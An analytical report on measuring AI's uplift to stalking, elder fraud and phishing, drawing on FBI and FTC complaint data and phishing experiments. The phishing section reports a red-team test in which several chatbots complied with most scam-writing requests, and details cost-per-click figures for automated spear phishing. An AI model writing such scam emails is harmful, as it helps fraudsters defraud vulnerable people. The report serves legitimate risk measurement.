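# Measuring how much AI adds to stalking, elder fraud and other everyday crimes against individuals

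## What uplift means for a small crime

Generative AI, software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, has become a tool of ordinary crime. Fraudsters use it to imitate a relative's voice on the phone or keep up a false romance by text message. Other offenders can use it to find where a person lives, harass a former partner, or turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, describes documented cases of serious harm from such uses but finds little systematic data on how often they happen or how severe they are. The cases show that AI plays a part in these crimes, but not whether the crimes occur or succeed more often than they would have without it.

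These crimes are small in that each has a single victim, takes modest skill, and can be committed by one person or a small group. The offender often knows the victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022), a report to Congress, contains the national stalking survey that the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran in 2019. Of an estimated 3.4 million victims, 67% knew their stalker, and a quarter named a current or former partner. An ex-husband already knows the school run and the victim's sister's address, so he doesn't need software to find them.

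Much of the research on AI misuse concerns crimes where one success is a disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on a power grid. Everyday crimes against individuals do their harm through repetition, and the total can still be very large. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent wrote that AI financial scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". At $9,000 a victim, $20 billion would be about 2.2 million thefts. The respondent's figure is a total, so we cannot tell from it how many of those thefts would have happened without AI.

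### A difference between two conditions

Uplift is the difference between what an offender achieves with AI and what the same offender would have achieved without it. The no-AI condition, or baseline, might be an email that a person wrote, a web search, or a people-search site that sells addresses and relatives' names. Nobody can observe both conditions for one offender on one occasion, so researchers reconstruct the missing one from a comparison group, an earlier period or an informed guess. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts on human uplift studies, which are experiments that compare people doing a task with AI and without it. One expert said the comparison is "always relative to something".

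In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described a fraud in which a caller pretends to be a grandson in jail and asks for bail money. It did not mention AI. Over twelve months people reported losing $41 million to callers who posed as family or friends, up from $26 million the year before. Among people aged 70 and over who mailed cash, the median loss was $9,000.

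Now suppose the caller uses a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like the real grandson, and a grandmother mails $9,000. The case counts as AI-enabled fraud. Whether AI added anything depends on what she would have done if she had heard a stranger's voice, and the 2018 complaints show that plenty of people paid. The uplift is zero if she would have paid anyway. If she would have hung up, the clone made the attempt succeed. And if the caller would never have phoned without the software, AI added the attempt itself.

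Totals of AI-enabled crime don't measure uplift. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), which builds on complaints to the FBI, put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025. Calculating uplift would require subtracting what the same offenders would have taken without AI, and complaint forms don't contain that figure.

This point has already come up in the debate about open models, AI systems whose trained parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what older technology, closed models or some other reference point already allows. The paper applied a six-step checklist to seven earlier analyses of misuse. A 2023 analysis of spear-phishing, deceptive email tailored to its recipient, lacked the step that calls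 for evidence of marginal risk. That analysis may still be correct, but it does not on its own establish an increase in risk. The paper treats sexual images of specific people as a case where open models do bring new risk. The baseline is still well above zero, since a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.

Measured uplift can depend on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a woman's new address takes six hours in public records, ten minutes on a people-search site and eight minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot saves almost six hours compared with the records, but only two minutes compared with the website. Paskov and colleagues also warn that AI is spreading into everyday tools, so last year's baseline may no longer be a realistic alternative. Uplift does not have to be positive,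 and they call the name "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these experiments find no improvement in performance.

### Attempts, success and loss

For crimes that take money, harm splits into three factors:

harm = number of attempts × success rate × average loss

The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the offender's aim. Frequency is the number of attempts or offences in a given period. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-factor version for computer crime, which separates the number of offenders from the number of attempts each one makes in a year. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability, and "volume uplift" as the total number of attempts with AI divided by the baseline total.

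An invented example shows why the factors need to be treated separately. A caller reaches 1,000 people with a distress scam, posing as a relative who needs money at once. Five of them (0.5%) pay, losing $9,000 each and $45,000 in total. The table shows what happens when AI changes one factor or another.

| Invented scenario | Calls | Success rate | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | $45,000 |
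| More convincing calls | 1,000 | 0.75% | 7.5 | $67,500 |
| Three times as many calls | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 | $135,000 |
| Both changes | 3,000 | 0.75% | 22.5 | $202,500 |
| Three times as many calls, with the extra 2,000 succeeding at 0.125% | 3,000 | 0.25% | 7.5 | $67,500 |

(The half victims are averages over many such callers.)

Making the calls more convincing adds $22,500 to the harm, while making more of them adds $90,000. An experiment that plays cloned voices to some volunteers and human voices to others measures success per attempt, so it would miss the larger effect. If both factors change, they multiply, and the harm increases by $157,500, more than the $112,500 total of the two separate increases.

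The third row assumes that the extra 2,000 people are as susceptible as the first 1,000, which may well be too generous. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* treats the choice of victims as a classification problem, in which people the offender approaches without any return are false positives, and each has a cost. As viable victims become rarer, the fraction of them that an offender can attack at a profit drops sharply. This limits how far a fraudster can expand, but the limit depends on the cost of a wasted approach, which automation could lower.

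*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) handles the same problem in a model of computer intrusion by giving the additional, AI-enabled attempts a separate success rate. In the model, AI draws less skilled people toward the hardest targets, where most of them fail, so the added attempts succeed less often than experienced attackers' attempts. On easier targets, the modelled success rate with AI is above the baseline.

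The last row of the table applies this idea to phone calls. The extra calls succeed only a quarter as often as the original ones, yet the total loss rises to $67,500, the same total that the more convincing calls produced. The average success rate falls by half, so anyone who looked only at that rate would conclude that AI had made the caller worse at fraud.

AI's effect on the volume of crime may matter most in practice. Of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, phishing by amateurs showed the biggest overall uplift from the AI of late 2025, and it was one of the two with the biggest volume uplift. These numbers come from language models that stood in for human experts, and Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative. Nine human experts also estimated the factors for one ransomware scenario, an attack that locks a firm's files until it pays. Their estimates varied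 much more for quantities, such as the number of offenders and attempts, than for probabilities.

Average loss can also change. In its December 2025 report on older consumers, the FTC said people aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, up from about $600 million in 2020. Reports of losses above $100,000 drove much of the increase. A fraudster who keeps a victim engaged for longer and empties a retirement account does more harm without making another call or deceiving another person. The $9,000 in the invented example matches the FTC's median for mailed cash, but the formula uses the mean, which a few six-figure losses can pull far above the median.

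### Crimes that money does not capture

Stalking has no obvious equivalent of the payment in a fraud. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counts someone as a victim if repeated unwanted contacts or behaviours cause them fear or substantial emotional distress, or would cause a reasonable person to feel either. To measure uplift, researchers therefore need other outcomes, especially the time it takes to find the victim, the number of contacts, how long the stalking lasts and how much fear it causes.

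Time matters when the offender does not know where the victim is. In the 2019 survey, nearly 42% of victims of traditional stalking, which covers conduct such as following someone or waiting outside their home, said the offender had pestered friends or family for information about their whereabouts. Asking around is slow and conspicuous, and it could also serve as a baseline for timing a search with AI. A former partner who already has the address gains nothing from faster searching until the victim moves.

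Counting offences would miss much of what AI could add to stalking. In the U.S. Department of Justice figures, 58% of stalking victims reported two to ten incidents, 7% reported more than fifty, and 11% reported too many to count. An offender who automated messages could move a victim from the first group to the last, but this would still count as one offence. Stalking also lasts far longer than a laboratory session, and for 24% of victims it lasted two years or more.

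Measuring how AI affects victims' fear takes more than a yes-or-no question. According to the US CDC's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), 98.7% of women who had experienced stalking felt afraid, threatened or concerned for their own or others' safety. When nearly everyone answers yes, the question can barely distinguish stalking with AI from stalking without it. Victims differ more in what they fear. In the 2019 survey, 61% feared not knowing what would happen next, 55% feared that the behaviour would never stop, and 16% feared death.

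A sexualised image can humiliate the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the relevant outcomes are how many people appear in such images, how many images exist and how far they spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent.

### The kinds of evidence

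The six main kinds of evidence on these crimes differ in which part of the harm they measure and whether they include a baseline.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint statistics | What victims report losing, and how reports change over time | Unreported losses, or what offenders would have taken without AI |
| Experiments | How AI changes the result when people face versions with and without it | How many offenders would make the attempt, or how often |
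| Red-team tests, in which researchers pose as offenders | What an AI system will do for a person who asks | Whether a real offender would ask, or would succeed with the answer |
| Case reports from courts, police and the press | How a particular offender used AI | How common such cases are, or how this one would have gone without AI |
| Platform counts | How much harmful material or activity a company or researcher finds on a service | What they miss, or what offenders do elsewhere |
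| Offender forums | What offenders discuss, sell and complain about | Whether their claims are true, or what silent offenders do |

Under-reporting makes it hard to measure how much harm AI adds. Only 29% of stalking victims in the 2019 survey went to the police, and many fraud victims stay quiet out of embarrassment. The FTC estimates that older people lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, from the consumer news site ConsumerAffairs. If AI raised losses by a tenth, the added harm would be about $1 billion at the low end of that range and $8 billion at the high end. Estimates of computer crime have varied even more. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, 2026) set out to narrow a range of plausible figures that had spanned several orders of magnitude.

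Red-team tests can include a rough baseline. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their partners, scored chatbot answers against what an ordinary web search provides. That comparison shows whether a chatbot gives an offender better information, but it doesn't measure whether more victims pay. It also covers only text, and the AI Security Institute notes that synthetic images, audio and video may provide a different level of uplift.

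Outside the laboratory, researchers can get a baseline from a natural experiment, such as the launch or restriction of a feature, by comparing what happened before and after it. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that researchers make too little use of staggered product launches for this purpose. The method has considerable appeal for small crimes because a good platform count could show a change in the number of offences, which an experiment on persuasion cannot. But offenders, victims and moderators may all change their behaviour in the same weeks, and researchers have to separate those changes from the effect of the feature.

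## The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a national website where people report online crime, and in 2025 it began to track complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints that year, with $893 million in losses. The IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.9 billion, so AI-related cases made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

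Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million, or 39% of the AI-related total, which is close to their 37% share of all losses reported to the IC3.

The FBI reports surprisingly small losses from distress scams, at a little over $5 million. Its wording doesn't make clear whether this covers only calls with cloned voices or every distress scam. Either way, the figure is probably far from complete, since it is only about an eighth of the $41 million in the FTC's 2018 figures. The two agencies collect complaints through different channels, so the lower number isn't evidence that losses declined.

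### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and the loss, but the definition doesn't require anyone to examine a recording or a video. A grandmother's complaint counts if she writes that the voice on the phone must have been AI, but not if she writes only that a man pretended to be her grandson, even if he used a voice clone.

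The count therefore misses victims who never noticed AI. This error could be very large when the fraud is carried out in text. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations, and recipients have no good way of knowing whether a person or AI wrote the messages. The FBI also compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud of every kind, and concludes that many victims fail to recognise AI's part in the fraud. The gap between the two figures doesn't show that, because it could also arise if most investment fraudsters used no AI. Which explanation is right depends on how many fraudsters use AI, which victims are unlikely to know.

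Other victims assume AI where there was none. It is more comfortable for them to believe that a scammer cloned their grandson's voice than that they mistook a stranger for him, and public warnings have made voice cloning a familiar explanation. Sometimes the guess may come from someone reporting on the victim's behalf. According to the FTC's 2025 report on older consumers, somebody else filed about 16% of the 2024 fraud reports for people aged 80 and over.

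The label can also cover frauds that used AI only as a selling point. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, describes actions against companies that misrepresented how much their AI products could help customers earn. Someone who reports losing savings to a fake AI trading program refers to AI in the complaint, whether or not the fraudster used any. The FBI's figures don't separate such cases, and even a modest share of them would matter because investment fraud makes up most of the AI-related losses.

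The FBI's tables also contain two discrepancies. A complaint can get the AI label only once it has a crime type, so the breakdown by type should add up to the total. It adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out 40% of the complaints and about a tenth of the losses. The FBI also gives two different figures for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency: 7,623 complaints with losses of $659 million in one table, and 8,712 complaints with losses of $742 million in another. These discrepancies are a reason not to read much into small differences, though they don't overturn the 4% figure.

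The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. This gap is much weaker evidence that AI helps fraudsters take more from each victim once the complaints are broken down by type, as calculated here from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
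|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud, including distress scams | 626 | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 574 | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 5.2% | $1,900 | $1,300 |

Much of the overall difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, makes up at least 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. In romance and tech-support fraud, the average AI-related loss is below the average for that type of fraud. Even if AI-related losses were higher in every type, that would not show uplift from AI, because someone who has lost $145,000 has more reason to reread the messages and write a long complaint, and long complaints are more likely to mention AI.

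Dollar totals are a poor measure of harassment and stalking. The IC3 received 763 AI-related complaints in this category, more than in romance fraud, but they account for only $1.4 million of the $893 million in reported losses.

### How much of the rise AI could explain

Older people's reported losses rose by 59% in 2025, to $7.75 billion. The FBI's percentage implies about $4.9 billion in 2024 and an increase of just under $2.9 billion. The IC3 did not record AI in 2024, so nobody knows how much of older people's $352 million in AI-related losses was new. If all of it was, the calculation is:

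$352 million ÷ $2.9 billion ≈ 12%

So the recorded AI-related losses could account for at most about an eighth of the rise.

Undercounting could change this a great deal. AI-related losses would equal the whole increase if the true figure were about eight times the recorded one, which would mean AI was involved in 37% of the money that older people reported losing, instead of 4.5%. That is conceivable, because people over 60 lost $3.5 billion to investment fraud alone, and AI involvement in about four-fifths of that would be enough.

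But even a perfect count of AI-related losses would not measure uplift. If every fraudster began drafting messages with a chatbot and victims paid exactly as much as before, the AI-related share of losses would be 100% and the uplift would be zero. The reported share could also be close to zero while the uplift was very large, if fraudsters used AI to write to ten times as many people and none of the new victims mentioned AI.

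### Cryptocurrency, reporting habits and the earlier trend

Several other things changed in the same period. Among people over 60, losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to $4.3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. That is more than half of the total rise in this age group's losses. The growth started earlier. The FTC found that older people's reported losses through cryptocurrency payments grew more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2024, and those through bank transfers more than eightfold.

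Roughly three-quarters or more of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, so the two are not competing explanations. As with the AI label, a loss that involved cryptocurrency might have happened without it, since some of the victims who paid that way would have sent a bank transfer if the fraudster had asked for one.

Reporting habits also affect these figures, since complaints can rise because there is more crime or because more people report it. The 59% rise in older people's losses combines a 37% rise in complaints with a 16% rise in the average loss (1.37 × 1.16 ≈ 1.59). In the FBI's figures, nearly half of the additional complaints from older people concerned phishing and spoofing, in which scammers send messages or make calls while posing as a legitimate company. Older people's complaints of this kind rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. Over the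 same two years, phishing and spoofing complaints from people of all ages fell from 298,878 to 191,561.

It is hard to believe that older people's share of the victims of a shrinking crime really rose seventeenfold. A change in how people fill in the form, or in how analysts classify what they write, seems more likely. For instance, complainants don't have to give their age, so the over-60 count can grow simply because more older complainants give it. These complaints involve little money ($77 million in 2025), so they distort the number of complaints much more than the losses.

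A better form produces more reports, even if the amount of fraud stays the same. The FTC cites a study by two economists, Grosz and Raval, of a redesign that made the agency's reporting website easier to use. Reports increased substantially, and the share of people who filed one grew most among older people.

The longer trend allows a crude comparison of reported losses before and after the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI to a mass public. Losses reported to the IC3 rose 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. Over the next three years they grew by 21%, 33% and 26%.

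Losses grew fastest before chatbots were in wide use, so their rise since 2022 is weak evidence for an AI effect. AI may still have had an effect. The pandemic moved much of life online and probably inflated the earlier growth, and the later growth might have been even slower without AI.

### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

The estimates of $148 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud start from the same FBI figures. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) sets out the method, which is to divide reported losses by the share of victims who report. For that share the federation uses 14%, from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults. One divided by 0.14 is about 7.1, and in its July update the Consumer Federation of America multiplied the 2025 losses by that number:

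$20.877 billion × 7.1 = $148.2 billion

$893 million × 7.1 = $6.3 billion

The smaller sum is part of the larger one, although the Consumer Federation of America said in a press release that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

Different reporting rates give very different results. The table applies several of them to the 2025 figures.

| Assumed reporting rate | Multiplier | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
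|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.8 | $80 billion | $3.4 billion | 4.3% |
| 20% | 5 | $104 billion | $4.5 billion | 4.3% |
| 14% | 7.1 | $148 billion | $6.3 billion | 4.3% |
| 10% | 10 | $209 billion | $8.9 billion | 4.3% |
| 4% | 25 | $522 billion | $22.3 billion | 4.3% |

The share in the last column stays the same because every figure is multiplied by the same number. The multiplier adjusts for victims who don't report the crime, but not for those who report it without mentioning AI or who mention AI when the fraudster used none. Every problem with the AI label therefore also affects the $6.3 billion figure.

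The Consumer Federation of America calls 14% a conservative reporting rate because several other studies found lower ones. But a Pew Research Center survey in April 2025 found that 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack contacted law enforcement. The federation objects that this may overstate reporting among all fraud victims, some of whom lost nothing. A calculation of losses should use the rate for people who lost money, however, and Pew's rate would cut the AI-related estimate to about $3.4 billion.

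The multiplier may also be too low. The 14% figure refers to reports to the police, and someone who reports a fraud to local police may never file with the IC3. In 2018 the IC3's director estimated that its complaints represented only 10% to 12% of victims. In addition, the survey covered individuals, whereas the IC3 total includes about $3 billion in business email compromise, a fraud aimed largely at companies.

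The biggest uncertainty is whether people who lose a lot report more often than people who lose a little. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that they may, but uses one reporting rate for everyone because no reliable national estimate of the difference exists. The difference matters a lot because, in the FTC's 2024 data, 13% of the people who reported losing money lost $10,000 or more, and their losses made up 93% of the dollars.

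The FTC's high estimate of losses is $195.9 billion for people of all ages. It assumes that the agency's database holds 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. Those rates come from nine FTC cases in which a researcher checked how many known victims had complained, and none of the nine had an average loss of $10,000 or more. The low estimate, $31.3 billion, uses the same rates for losses under $10,000 but assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it.

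The FTC's two estimates correspond to multipliers of about 15 and 2.5. Applied to the FBI's AI-related losses, they would give a total between $2.2 billion and $13.7 billion. The average AI-related complaint involves nearly $40,000, so if large losses are better reported, the true multiplier for AI-related losses may well be toward the lower end. But there is little evidence about how often people who lose that much report it.

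### Other official figures and vendors' estimates

The FTC received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. As in the FBI's data, investment scams accounted for the largest share, at $7.9 billion. The agency sorts these losses by type of fraud, method of contact and method of payment, but gives no figure for AI. Its database also includes complaints from the IC3, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

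Official figures differ widely even for the same age group in the same year. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024 according to the FTC, and about $4.9 billion according to the FBI. The FTC figure leaves out IC3 complaints because the two systems record age differently. Bagdoyan (2026), in *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, told Congress on behalf of its audit agency that the US government has neither a common definition of scams nor a single estimate of what they cost. The agency had recommended both in 2025, and the FBI disagreed. Without a shared definition of a scam, the government will not have a comparable count of AI-related scams soon.

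In Australia, reported scam losses fell by 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Bagdoyan notes that the Australian government credits the fall to its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings together government, police, industry and consumer groups. The figure covers all scams and doesn't separate out those that used AI. AI may have made some frauds more successful that year, but any such effect was too small to stop total reported losses from falling.

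Companies that sell fraud detection also publish estimates, and large numbers help them sell it. One of them, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, reported in 2025 that North American financial institutions lost more than five dollars indirectly for every dollar they lost directly to fraud. The Consumer Federation of America cites this as a sign that its own total is too low, though it didn't use the figure to calculate that total. The estimate covers fraud in general and doesn't measure AI's contribution.

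Vendors' indexes of AI-generated attacks warrant even more caution, because a vendor can count only what its software flags among its own customers. Its index may rise because it has signed up more banks or made its detector more sensitive, even if fraudsters' behavior hasn't changed.

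## Phishing emails sent to 108 older volunteers

Complaint figures lack a baseline, but an experiment can provide one by sending AI-written scam emails to some people and human-written ones to others. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with the news agency Reuters to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older American volunteers, 12 of whom clicked a link in them. They did not send human-written emails for comparison.

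### Nine emails and twelve clicks

The volunteers belonged to two Californian organisations for older people, a large community in the south of the state and a computer club in the north. They were unpaid and had agreed to take part in what the researchers described as a behavioural study on emails. Each person received one to three emails within a few days. Each link was unique, so a server could record which ones people opened. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the study.

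Reporters had used chatbots to write several dozen emails. According to Reuters (2025), they then picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool people, as a criminal group might, so the result depends on the reporters' judgement as well as the chatbots' writing. In a separate test of six models' safeguards, Heiding and Lermen found that four models complied with at least 70% of requests for at least one kind of scam, while Claude and GPT-5 resisted best.

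Twelve of the 108 volunteers, or 11%, clicked. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well) is wide, from roughly 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen report 268 emails in total, so about 4.5% of the emails drew a click. Their counts for the individual models add up to 269, and the intervals in the table are calculated here from those counts.

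| Model | Emails | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 5% to 16% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1% to 10% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 1% to 22% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10% |

All five intervals overlap, so these results don't reliably show that Meta AI wrote the most effective scam emails or that ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote the least effective. Even if every model's emails had the same 4.5% chance of a click, a batch of 40 would draw no clicks about 16% of the time, and a batch of 33 about 22%.

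Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 sent, while DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's together drew none from 73. Luck is a less likely explanation for this difference, but it doesn't show that Meta AI writes better scams. The study used only nine different emails from five models, about two per model, so each model's click rate depended heavily on what its emails offered. One of Meta AI's emails promised a discount programme for seniors, and another model might have done as well with the same offer. Reuters itself says that the study wasn't designed to compare the models.

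### The missing human-written emails

No volunteer received a scam email written by a person, so the study shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but not that they work better than human-written ones. If human-written emails had fooled 5% of the volunteers, the uplift from AI would be positive. At 11% it would be zero, and at 20% it would be negative.

For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, which found that 5.8% of the test scam emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 fooled the recipient. The equivalent figure for the older volunteers is slightly lower, at 4.5% of emails. The 11% figure for the volunteers isn't directly comparable because it counts people, most of whom received more than one email. Comparing the two groups reveals little about AI, since retired people at home and employees at work differ in too many other ways.

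The result would also depend heavily on which human-written email was used for comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one in which researchers sent eight different emails to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but it reached 37.3% for an email that threatened the students' course registration. An AI-written email with an 11% click rate would look weak compared with that one but dangerous compared with a clumsy one. A fair trial would need several AI-written and several human-written emails, and many more volunteers.

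Heiding and Lermen think 11% may be too low. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several unfamiliar messages within days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Members of a computer club may also be better than most older people at spotting a scam. But the reporters sent only their nine most promising emails, and a criminal's average email would probably do worse. The study can't show which of these effects is larger.

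Clicks also don't measure financial losses, since even a victim who clicks and hands over card details may lose nothing. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on the discount email, though he told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount. The previous Christmas, he had given his credit card details to real scammers who claimed that he owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

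There is no good estimate of how many clicks end in a payment, so Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, used rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. At those rates, the twelve clicks in California would have produced less than one paying victim on average.

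### Level with the experts in 2024

That 2024 trial did have comparison groups. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university campuses and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received an email adapted from ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.
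- The expert group received an invitation to apply for research work, which the researchers wrote using established rules of persuasion. Everyone in the group got the same email.
- For the fully automated group, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote an individual email with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- For the last group, the tool did the same work, but two of the researchers could correct its findings and its text.

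In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for the AI emails with human help. The models are now outdated, but the trial is still useful because it compared AI with both a control group and the experts' email.

AI did not raise the success rate for an expert, whose own email did just as well. For a novice who would otherwise have sent ordinary spam, it raised the rate from 12% to 54%. The uplift from an AI that matches experts therefore depends on how well the offender could have done without it.

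Heiding also led an earlier trial, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails from GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. The two trials used different people and emails, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast the models improved.

The experts' email and the fully automated ones had matching click rates, but the groups were too small to show that they work equally well. The published rates imply 13 clicks among 24 people for the experts' email and 14 among 26 for the fully automated ones, so the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The advantage over ordinary spam is much more certain, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 42 points.

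The trial also varied both who wrote the emails and whether they were personalized. The AI emails drew on each person's work and interests, while the experts sent everyone the same general invitation. Experts who had looked up each recipient might have done better than the AI. The figure for novices probably also overstates how much AI helps, because the researchers had spent a lot of time refining the model's instructions. A novice with an ordinary chatbot would not have those instructions, and a novice without AI could copy a good human-written email instead of sending bad spam.

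### What a click costs

AI can also make each attempt cheaper, for experts and novices alike. Heiding and colleagues estimated how much labour each kind of email takes, and added one cent per email for sending and four cents for running the AI. For a fraudster abroad they valued labour at $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia. On those figures, an expert's email costs:

30 minutes × $5.47 an hour + $0.01 ≈ $2.75

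A fully automated email costs:

1 minute × $5.47 an hour + $0.05 ≈ $0.14

Dividing by the click rate gives the cost of a click.

| Kind of email | Labour per email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 15 min | $1.38 | 12% | about $12 |
| Expert | 30 min | $2.75 | 54% | about $5 |
| Fully automated AI | 1 min | $0.14 | 54% | $0.26 |
| AI with human help | 4 min 24 s | $0.45 | 56% | $0.81 |

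By this estimate, AI matches an expert's success rate at about a twentieth of the cost per click. The saving could also make unprofitable attempts profitable. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. An expert's email then earns about $1.73 on average but costs $2.75, so a fraudster seeking a profit would not send it. The automated email earns about $1.72 and costs 14 cents. In that case, the fraudster would make the attempt only because of AI, and every resulting victim would be an additional one.

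However, the estimate overstates the cost of the manual emails. It includes 30 minutes of labour for every expert email, but in the trial the experts wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. Half an hour of work spread over 24 people costs about 12 cents per email and 23 cents per click, slightly less than the AI's 26 cents. The objection is stronger for ordinary spam, because nobody spends a quarter of an hour writing a new email for each recipient. AI is therefore cheaper only when each recipient needs a different email. Heiding and colleagues accept that one shared email is unlikely to work on a large and varied group.

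The 30-minute figure is rough. According to the peer-reviewed version of the trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers did the manual research themselves, to match the speed of experienced criminals. They researched only four targets and spent about 34 minutes on each.

The table also leaves out the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. A fraudster would need to target about 2,900 people to earn that back if clicks convert to payments at the highest assumed rate, and about 54,000 at the lowest. Building the tool makes no sense for someone who wants to defraud one elderly neighbour. That person could still ask a chatbot for a single email, but would save perhaps only half an hour.

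### Personalised phishing in 2026

A much larger trial has since compared real clicks on AI-written and human-written emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Some received a generic email written by either a person or an AI model. Others received an email tailored to information about them from a web search. For 100 of these, a senior researcher tailored the emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

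Czybik and colleagues report that personalised AI emails almost tripled the click rate, from 3.7% or 4.1% for generic emails to 10.0%. But everyone who got a personalised email had information about themselves online, while most people who got generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random sample of people with information online, which allows a fairer comparison. The table covers only people with information online, and its click rates are calculated here as a share of delivered emails.

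| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, AI-written | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Personalised, AI-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Personalised AI emails did about twice as well as the generic human one on this comparison, and one and a half times as well as the generic AI one. That is a clear gain, but well short of a tripling. The difference between the generic human and AI emails is too small to mean much. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested the same question on roughly 9,000 employees of another university, and Czybik and colleagues summarise it as finding that AI emails matched human ones.

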